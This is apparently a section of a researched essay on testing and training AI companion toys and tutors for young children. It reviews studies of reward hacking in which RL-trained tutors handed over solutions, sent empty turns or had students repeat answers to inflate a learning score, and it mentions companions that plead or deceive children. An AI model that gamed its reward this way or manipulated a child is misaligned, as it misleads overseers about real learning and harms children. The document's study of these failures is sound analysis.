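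The model is more useful for working out how large an effect at age five would need to be to make a noticeable difference at 17. If even an optimistic estimate of the early effect made almost no difference at 17, a long trial to detect the later effect would waste money. A manufacturer could also use the model to find which disputed assumption changes the answer most, and collect better data on it. Here, the mother's mental health and the other added influences changed it most.

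### A month with a simulated child

LifeSim simulates children's outcomes but not their conversations. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) does the reverse. In its framework, TSJ, language models play children and young adults who talk to an AI companion every day for a month. The researchers tested six models on 24 kinds of risk, each with three simulated users with different levels of psychological vulnerability. This produced 432 trials of 30 days each, or 12,960 simulated days, with up to seven turns of conversation a day.

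Each simulated child's psychological state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety. At the end of each day, a language model reads the conversation and moves each number up or down by at most 0.2. Another language model turns the new numbers into the child's private thoughts, which guide what the child says the next day. The child also remembers some earlier conversations. GPT-4o played the children aged three to six, and it was also one of the six models under test.

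GPT-4.1 then scored each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). For example, a toy gets 0 if it tells a child it will starve unless she charges it, and 4 if it kindly explains why machines don't feel pain. Three experts scored 100 of the conversations without seeing GPT-4.1's scores, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers' main conclusion is that short tests overstate safety. To show this, they calculated the share of trials whose average score so far was at least as high as their first-day score. That share is 100% on the first day by definition. By day 30 it had fallen to 47% overall, ranging from 37.5% to 55.6% depending on the model.

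That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's scores varied at random without getting worse overall, roughly half the trials would still end with an average below their first score. If a trial starts with a 4, the top score, its average falls below 4 after a single imperfect day and can never return. The researchers also report that the share hardly changed after day 20, and recommend tests of at least that length, or 140 turns. But by then one more day can't change an average very much, so the curve would have levelled off anyway. Long conversations may well make models less safe, but average scores for each day would be a much better way to test this.

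Even a clear decline would not show that children are harmed. The simulated child becomes more anxious about separation only when a language model judges that she should, and the researchers chose how fast that can happen. If real three-year-olds forget about the toy after a week, or become attached to it in a single afternoon, the simulation would not show it. The researchers present the simulation as a way to probe for risks and say the simulated users aren't meant to represent the population.

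The simulation can test the companion's side of the conversation, because the replies come from the real models. With children aged three to six, the models scored worst on discouraging the child from treating them as an unquestionable authority (2.24 out of 4) and on making clear that they aren't alive (2.41). Anyone can read those transcripts and judge whether a toy should talk like that, without knowing how it affects development. It would also be wrong to spend a month provoking a real child into asking a toy for dangerous advice. A manufacturer could run every new version of the bear through simulated months like these, have people read the worst-scoring conversations, and drop the versions that pleaded, deceived or gave dangerous instructions before any child used them.

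## What happens when a marker is rewarded

Screening with simulated children can remove bears that plead or deceive, but the manufacturer must still improve the rest. A standard vocabulary test is the best-supported marker for children aged three to six, so the manufacturer might train the bear to raise vocabulary scores. But a test that works well for comparing finished programmes can fail as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including things that no past programme did. Few preschools spend a year teaching the exact words in a vocabulary test, so the studies linking vocabulary to later reading include hardly any children who got high scores that way.

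*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines this failure by comparison with a base policy, such as the bear before training. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true goal in the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on that proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. A reasonable marker can therefore still do harm as a reward, because the correlation is based on the bear's behaviour before training, and training changes that behaviour.

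### Choosing the highest score

A marker can mislead even if no version of the bear does anything devious. Suppose the manufacturer has many slightly different versions (the figures here are invented). Their true effects on language at age six average zero and typically vary by 0.02 SD between versions. Each version also has an effect on the vocabulary test alone, perhaps because it happens to use words on the test. These effects also average zero, but vary by 0.06 SD and are unrelated to the true effects. A version's total effect on the test is the sum of the two.

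If both kinds of effect follow a bell curve, the expected true effect is a fixed share of the test effect:

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.06²) = 0.0004 / 0.0040 = 0.1

A version that raises test scores by 0.20 SD therefore has an expected true effect of only 0.02 SD, and about a 15% chance of a negative true effect. Testing more children wouldn't help, because the other 0.18 SD is a real effect on the test, not measurement error.

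Only about one version in 1,300 would score 0.20 SD or higher. A manufacturer comparing four bears would almost never see such a version, but training can reach one by making thousands of small changes and reinforcing those that raise the score.

Results from past programmes could make the manufacturer too optimistic, because programmes differ more than versions of one bear do. If the programmes' true effects varied by 0.05 SD and their test-only effects by 0.06 SD, the expected true share of a measured effect would be 0.0025 / 0.0061, or about 0.4. That is close to the slope in the Building Blocks trials. If the manufacturer applied this share to the winning bear, it would forecast a true effect of 0.08 SD, four times the actual effect.

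In this example the chosen bear is still slightly better than average. Rewarding the marker does harm on average only if the behaviour that raises the marker also damages the outcome. Suppose drilling test words raises scores by 0.30 SD but replaces so much conversation that children's language at age six falls by 0.05 SD. If the bear rarely drilled before training, the marker and the outcome could be positively correlated across all its behaviour, yet training it on the marker would produce a bear that drilled all day.

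### How a policy could raise each marker

Vocabulary is probably the easiest marker to game. The policy wouldn't need a copy of the test, because training would reinforce any word choices that happened to raise the score. This is an inference, since no study has trained a toy this way, but there is good evidence that teaching particular words can greatly change a test result. *Design and Evaluation of a Tutor Platform for Personalized Vocabulary Learning* (2018) compares children who were taught a word by a computer tutor with children who were not. The table shows the share of each group who chose the right answer on a test that teachers gave before and after the tutoring.

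| Word | Taught by the tutor | Not taught by the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| deciduous | 0% → 92% | 12% → 19% |
| identical | 33% → 92% | 18% → 29% |
| veterinarian | 50% → 100% | 63% → 70% |
| subtraction | 18% → 18% | 29% → 21% |

Only 10 to 13 children learned each of these words from the tutor, so the percentages are rough. The tutor's purpose was to teach words, so teaching them wasn't a way of gaming a test. But a manufacturer that tested children on these words would see a large gain, even if their language had otherwise stayed the same.

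Such gains can be narrow. According to the review *Social Media Web 2.0 Tools Adoption in Language and Literacy Development*, a 2022 study by Snell and colleagues found that children in a programme learned more of the target words than a control group but did no better on a standardised vocabulary test. The timing of the test matters too. *Efficacy of language intervention in the early years* reports that a 30-week programme raised scores by 0.83 to 1.18 SD on words taught in weeks 11 to 30. For words taught in the first ten weeks, the effect at the end was only about 0.25 SD and could have been due to chance. A reward based on a test straight after the lessons would favour whatever the bear had taught most recently.

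A policy rewarded for conversational turns could ask trivial questions. The bear could ask whether the top block was red, then whether it was blue, then whether it was big, instead of asking how the tower fell down, and each "no" would add a turn. This is also reasoning rather than an observed result, though a tutor called PEARL, described below, did start holding much longer conversations during training.

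Learners who talk more don't always learn more. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) examines text conversations between tutors and real students. Sessions in which students wrote 30% or more of the words had slightly smaller estimated effects than those in which they wrote 14% to 20%. The students were not toddlers, and those who wrote more may have differed in other ways, so this is only a reason not to assume that every extra turn helps.

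If the bear is rewarded each time a child carries on after a failure, it could offer puzzles that fail once and then work on the second try. The child would seem to persist without facing a hard problem. *MC-CPO* (2026) looks for a related pattern in records from real tutoring software, counting correct answers that did not raise the software's estimate of what the student had mastered. The paper treats these as evidence of reward hacking in practice. That seems too strong, because a correct answer may be useful revision even if the estimate doesn't change, and the pattern alone doesn't show that anyone trained the software to produce it. But the pattern does show that a reward for correct answers would often reinforce work that brought no measured progress.

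If self-regulation is measured by how quickly a child recovers from disappointment, a bear rewarded on that measure could do the calming for her. It might notice the first sob, tell her to breathe in, count to four and praise her for calming down. Her recovery time would fall, but she might be no better at calming down when the bear was in another room. Prompting could also be a good way to teach her if the bear gradually stopped, but the reward gives it no reason to stop, because every prompt speeds up her recovery. Again, this is reasoning and not an observed result.

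### Teachers who received prizes for exam scores

People also respond to rewards for test scores. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes an experiment with 100 Kenyan primary schools. A charity randomly chose 50 of them and, for two years, offered their teachers prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if pupils in grades 4 to 8 did well or improved in government exams.

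The charity foresaw that pushing weak pupils out before the exam would be one way to game the prizes, so it gave a very low score to any pupil who didn't take the exam. In most subjects an absent pupil counted as 15 points, while a pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25. Getting more of the enrolled pupils to turn up therefore became another easy way to gain points.

| Measure in the second year | Effect of the prizes |
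|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 SD |
| Pupils taking the government exam | +7 percentage points |
| Scores on the government exam | +0.14 SD |
| Scores on the charity's own exam, with no prizes | about 0 |

About two thirds of the gain in scores under the prize formula came from higher exam attendance. The drop-out rate did not fall. Teachers were no more likely to be at school or to set homework, but headmasters reported more test-preparation sessions. In the year after the programme ended, the gain had disappeared.

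The table makes the evidence from the two exams look clearer than it is. The gain on the government exam was only borderline significant, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits narrow coaching better than a general improvement in teaching. Unlike a policy trained only on a marker, these teachers also cared about their pupils for reasons other than the prizes.

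### Rewarding what a student can do after the lesson

The best experimental evidence on gaming in AI tutors comes from systems that teach maths to simulated students. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used a method called TutorRL to train one language model to tutor another. The two models discussed a problem for up to 16 turns, then the student model tried it several times with access to the whole conversation. The tutor's reward was the share of the student's answers that were correct, minus a penalty if another model judged that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly.

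The size of the penalty for telling the answer determines which behaviour training favours. Suppose telling the answer gives a success rate of 100% and good teaching gives 60% (invented figures). With a penalty of 0.3, telling gets a reward of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and teaching gets 0.6, so training favours telling. With a penalty of 0.5, telling gets 0.5, so training favours teaching.

The experiment shows how strong this incentive is.

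| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 points | 29% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36 points | 90% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 31 points | 25% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25 points | 11% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |

Without a penalty, training tripled both the apparent learning gain and the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. Tutors trained with small penalties also took shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to "2+3=?", even when instructed not to. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned in other contexts.

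*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tries to fix the test itself. Before the lesson, a student model attempts a variant of the problem 16 times. If the lesson asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the variant might use 34,034. The tutor then teaches the original problem. Afterwards, the student attempts the variant another 16 times with everything the tutor wrote replaced by the word "hidden", so it can see only its own side of the conversation.

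The reward is the student's gain as a share of the possible gain. If the student solves the variant 25% of the time before the lesson and 40% afterwards, the reward is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. A judge model also checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor didn't hand over the solution. If either check fails, the reward becomes −0.2, however much the student improved.

Macina and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using a small tutor model with 4 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of the tutor's replies that a separate scoring model scored higher than a human teacher's reply at the same point.

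| Training method | Simulated learning gain | Tutor handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Student tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The learning gain is practically the same in every row, so the test did not detect that the tutor handed over the solution almost twice as often without the gates. The student model seems to gain about 0.24 whether it works out a solution or copies one. Copying can survive the hidden-words test because a student who has just heard the answer may write it down in its own turn. Telling the student the answer no longer earned extra reward, but it wasn't penalized either, so training didn't remove it.

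The 13% in the last row is not evidence that leaving the tutor's words visible worked. That tutor often used up its word limit on private reasoning, so 40% of its conversations ended early and 27% of its turns reached the student as empty messages, which can't give anything away.

During development, the researchers saw the policy earn reward in other ways. One tutor told the student the answer and had the student repeat it, which put the answer in the part of the conversation left visible during the test. Other tutors sent turns with no content and were rewarded for the gain the student made alone. The judge's final rules forbid dictating words to the student and require some attempt at teaching.

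Training also removed a good teaching practice. The researchers classified the moves their largest tutor, a 27-billion-parameter model, made in separate conversations before and after training. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its moves, although nothing in the reward referred to them. But the tutor completely stopped assigning independent work, which teachers use to withdraw support gradually. Such work helps students on later problems, and each training episode covered only one problem, so the reward never included that benefit.

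This is the most worrying result for a toy. A good toy bear would help a child with a puzzle today, help less next week and eventually let her work alone. If the manufacturer scored each conversation separately, training would favour a bear that never withdrew its help. Scoring longer episodes would capture more of the benefit of withdrawing help, but it would also bring back the problems of delayed reward and credit assignment.

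All the students in these experiments were language models, which don't get bored, forget a lesson within days or become attached to the tutor. The comparison in the table also used only one training run per method, so some differences may not recur. The experiments show that a sensible learning test can fail to distinguish teaching from telling, but not how often this would happen with children.

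### More realistic students and more detailed judges

A simulator that behaves more like real learners might give a better reward. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on records from real learners of chess, English and maths. In chess, the simulators predicted a particular player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 acting as the student. After a tutor's advice, they switched to the correct move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

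For the second figure, a language model wrote the chess advice and a chess engine supplied the correct move. The figure has a weakness, because the simulator scored well if it switched to the engine's move, whether or not the real player would have followed the advice. A simulator that learns from almost every explanation may be easier to teach than a person.

Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to compute the reward for a chess tutor. The tutor gave advice on a real player's mistake, the simulator chose a new move, and the tutor received a higher reward if the move was better. Eight competitive players rated the resulting tutors without knowing which was which.

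| Reward used to train the tutor | Replies with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 playing the student | 72% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 91% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The players clearly preferred the StudentSim tutor. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student made more misleading errors than the one trained without reinforcement learning, so a fluent simulated student can be a poor source of reward. But the StudentSim reward also included separate checks for teaching style and for false descriptions of the board, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, and those checks alone could explain much of the improvement in accuracy and fit. The raters judged the advice, and nobody measured whether players who received it got better at chess.

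*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied more on the judge. Its reward model scores a whole maths conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, not leaking the answer, adapting to the student and emotional support. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but also lengthened the typical conversation from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. The reward didn't count rounds, but longer conversations probably gave the tutor more chances to show the qualities the judge scored.

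Chang and colleagues then added a penalty for conversations longer than the shortest completed one on the same problem. The average conversation fell to 6.9 rounds, and the overall score rose from 92.1 to 92.9. Most of the extra rounds therefore seem to have been unnecessary, at least by the judge's standards. But the scores for guidance and adapting to the student fell by several points, so some of the extra rounds may have been useful.

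Two checks give some evidence that PEARL didn't merely learn to score well with its own reward model. The improvement was about as large when an outside model scored it, and teachers who compared conversations blind preferred PEARL to the model it started from about two thirds of the time. They still preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to PEARL. As with the chess tutor, these results measure the quality of the teaching, not how much real students learned.

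*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that decides when students can use an AI assistant, with a reward based on theories of learning. In an experiment with 105 university students, those whose access the policy timed did better on a test afterwards than those with unrestricted access. This is stronger evidence than a simulated gain, because the test used people and was separate from the reward. However, the experiment covered only a short laboratory session with adults.

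### Testing something new, without help

In a transfer test, the child uses what she has learned on something the bear didn't teach. A tester could ask her to retell an unfamiliar story instead of asking for the word "deciduous". This would remove most of the benefit of drilling a fixed list.

Performance on a similar task is a better guide than performance on the taught one, but the two are related. In the study of on-demand tutoring, a session's estimated effect on the student's next problem had a correlation of 0.46 with its effect on problems involving similar skills. Gains tend to be smaller on tasks that are less like the taught one. *Oral vocabulary training program for Spanish third-graders with low socio-economic status*, a randomised trial, found no difference in reading comprehension on a test that contained none of the taught words.

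*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 American experiments on tutoring software. The average effect was 0.48 SD on researcher-made tests and 0.20 SD on standardised tests. The 0.48 estimate is very imprecise, but the gap resembles the one in the vocabulary studies. A manufacturer should therefore expect a smaller gain on a broad test, and will need more children to detect it. Training can also end up targeting a transfer test. If the tester always asks for a story about an animal, training may favour a bear that rehearses animal stories.

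Testing the child without the bear addresses a different problem. It would show whether she relies on the bear to prompt her through every disappointment, much as the exam without AI showed students' reliance on the ordinary chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' experiment.

Asking learners how much they have learned isn't a good substitute. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) cites an experiment in which students in demanding, active classes learned more than others but thought they had learned less. A parent watching a child solve puzzles easily with the bear's help could also misjudge how much the child is learning.

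Even on an unaided test, a child might do badly because she misses the bear or is shy with the tester, or do well because she was coached for that particular test. Hiding the tutor's words in the maths experiment was also a kind of unaided test, and the tutor kept handing over solutions.

### Gates, later tests and markers kept out of training

Gates work best for behaviour that people can recognise in a transcript. A manufacturer could give no reward to a conversation in which the bear gives dangerous advice, ignores a goodbye or dictates an answer for the child to repeat. A large gain on the marker can't outweigh a gate, as it could a small penalty.

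But a gate only covers problems someone has thought of, and it relies on the judge to detect them. The small tutor with both gates still handed over the solution in 31% of conversations, compared with 5% to 7% for two leading commercial models without this training. The 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9%, the same as before training. A gate also can't catch the gradual harm that Denton and colleagues warn about, because each conversation would pass on its own.

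Testing again after several months would reduce the reward for cramming. Leite and colleagues found average effects of 0.46 SD on tests straight after a programme and 0.16 SD on tests at the end of the school year. These figures come from different studies of different programmes, so the gap doesn't directly measure forgetting, but it fits the evidence on fadeout. The Kenyan results would have looked much less impressive a year later.

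Retesting after six months, rather than testing after three months, would reduce the number of training rounds possible in three years from twelve to six. The bear could also keep drilling the same words until the retest, so the manufacturer would have to change the words or take the bear away in between. Even an effect that lasts six months may have disappeared by age six.

A manufacturer can also keep some markers out of training and use them only as a check. The charity's own exam served this purpose in Kenya. In the selection example, the winning bear raises the rewarded test by 0.20 SD but has an expected true effect of 0.02 SD, so a second test with unrelated quirks would show an expected gain of 0.02 SD. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with about 970 children would have a good chance of detecting the 0.18 SD shortfall, far fewer than a trial would need to detect the true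 effect.

The check fails if the same trick raises scores on both tests. A bear that gets children used to answering a stranger's questions might raise their scores on vocabulary and executive function without improving either skill. The held-back test also loses its value if the manufacturer keeps retraining until a bear passes it, because the test is then being used to select the bear, even though its scores never entered the reward. The manufacturer would need new tests from time to time, preferably chosen and given by someone else.

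Rewarding the average of several markers would be a worthwhile improvement. If each marker in the example has its own unrelated quirks of 0.06 SD, the true share of a gain in that average rises from 10% with one marker to 18% with two and 36% with five. Most of the gain would still be specific to the tests, though, and the improvement would be smaller if the markers shared a weakness.

The manufacturer could also limit how far training moves the bear from its starting policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that keeps the new policy closer to the old one when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true goal. A tighter limit makes strange new strategies less likely, but it also limits improvement. To choose the right limit, the manufacturer would need to estimate the correlation, which would mean following an earlier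 group of children to age six.

### Systems for infants

Most of these defences require a learner who can attempt a task on request. An eight-month-old baby can't solve a new version of a problem or retell a story. Testing what she can do without help makes little sense either, because babies normally depend on adults to calm and feed them.

Simulation is also less helpful for baby care than for maths tutoring. Language models can play maths students because the whole lesson is text, and a program can check the answers. No existing simulator can both reproduce a baby's response to being rocked and reliably check whether the rocking did her any good.

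Researchers can still switch the system off, measure conversational turns and the parents' responsiveness, and repeat this some months later. Both markers are much better suited to checking a finished system than to training one. A fixed rule, such as the SNOO's call to a parent, is also practical whatever the reward favours.
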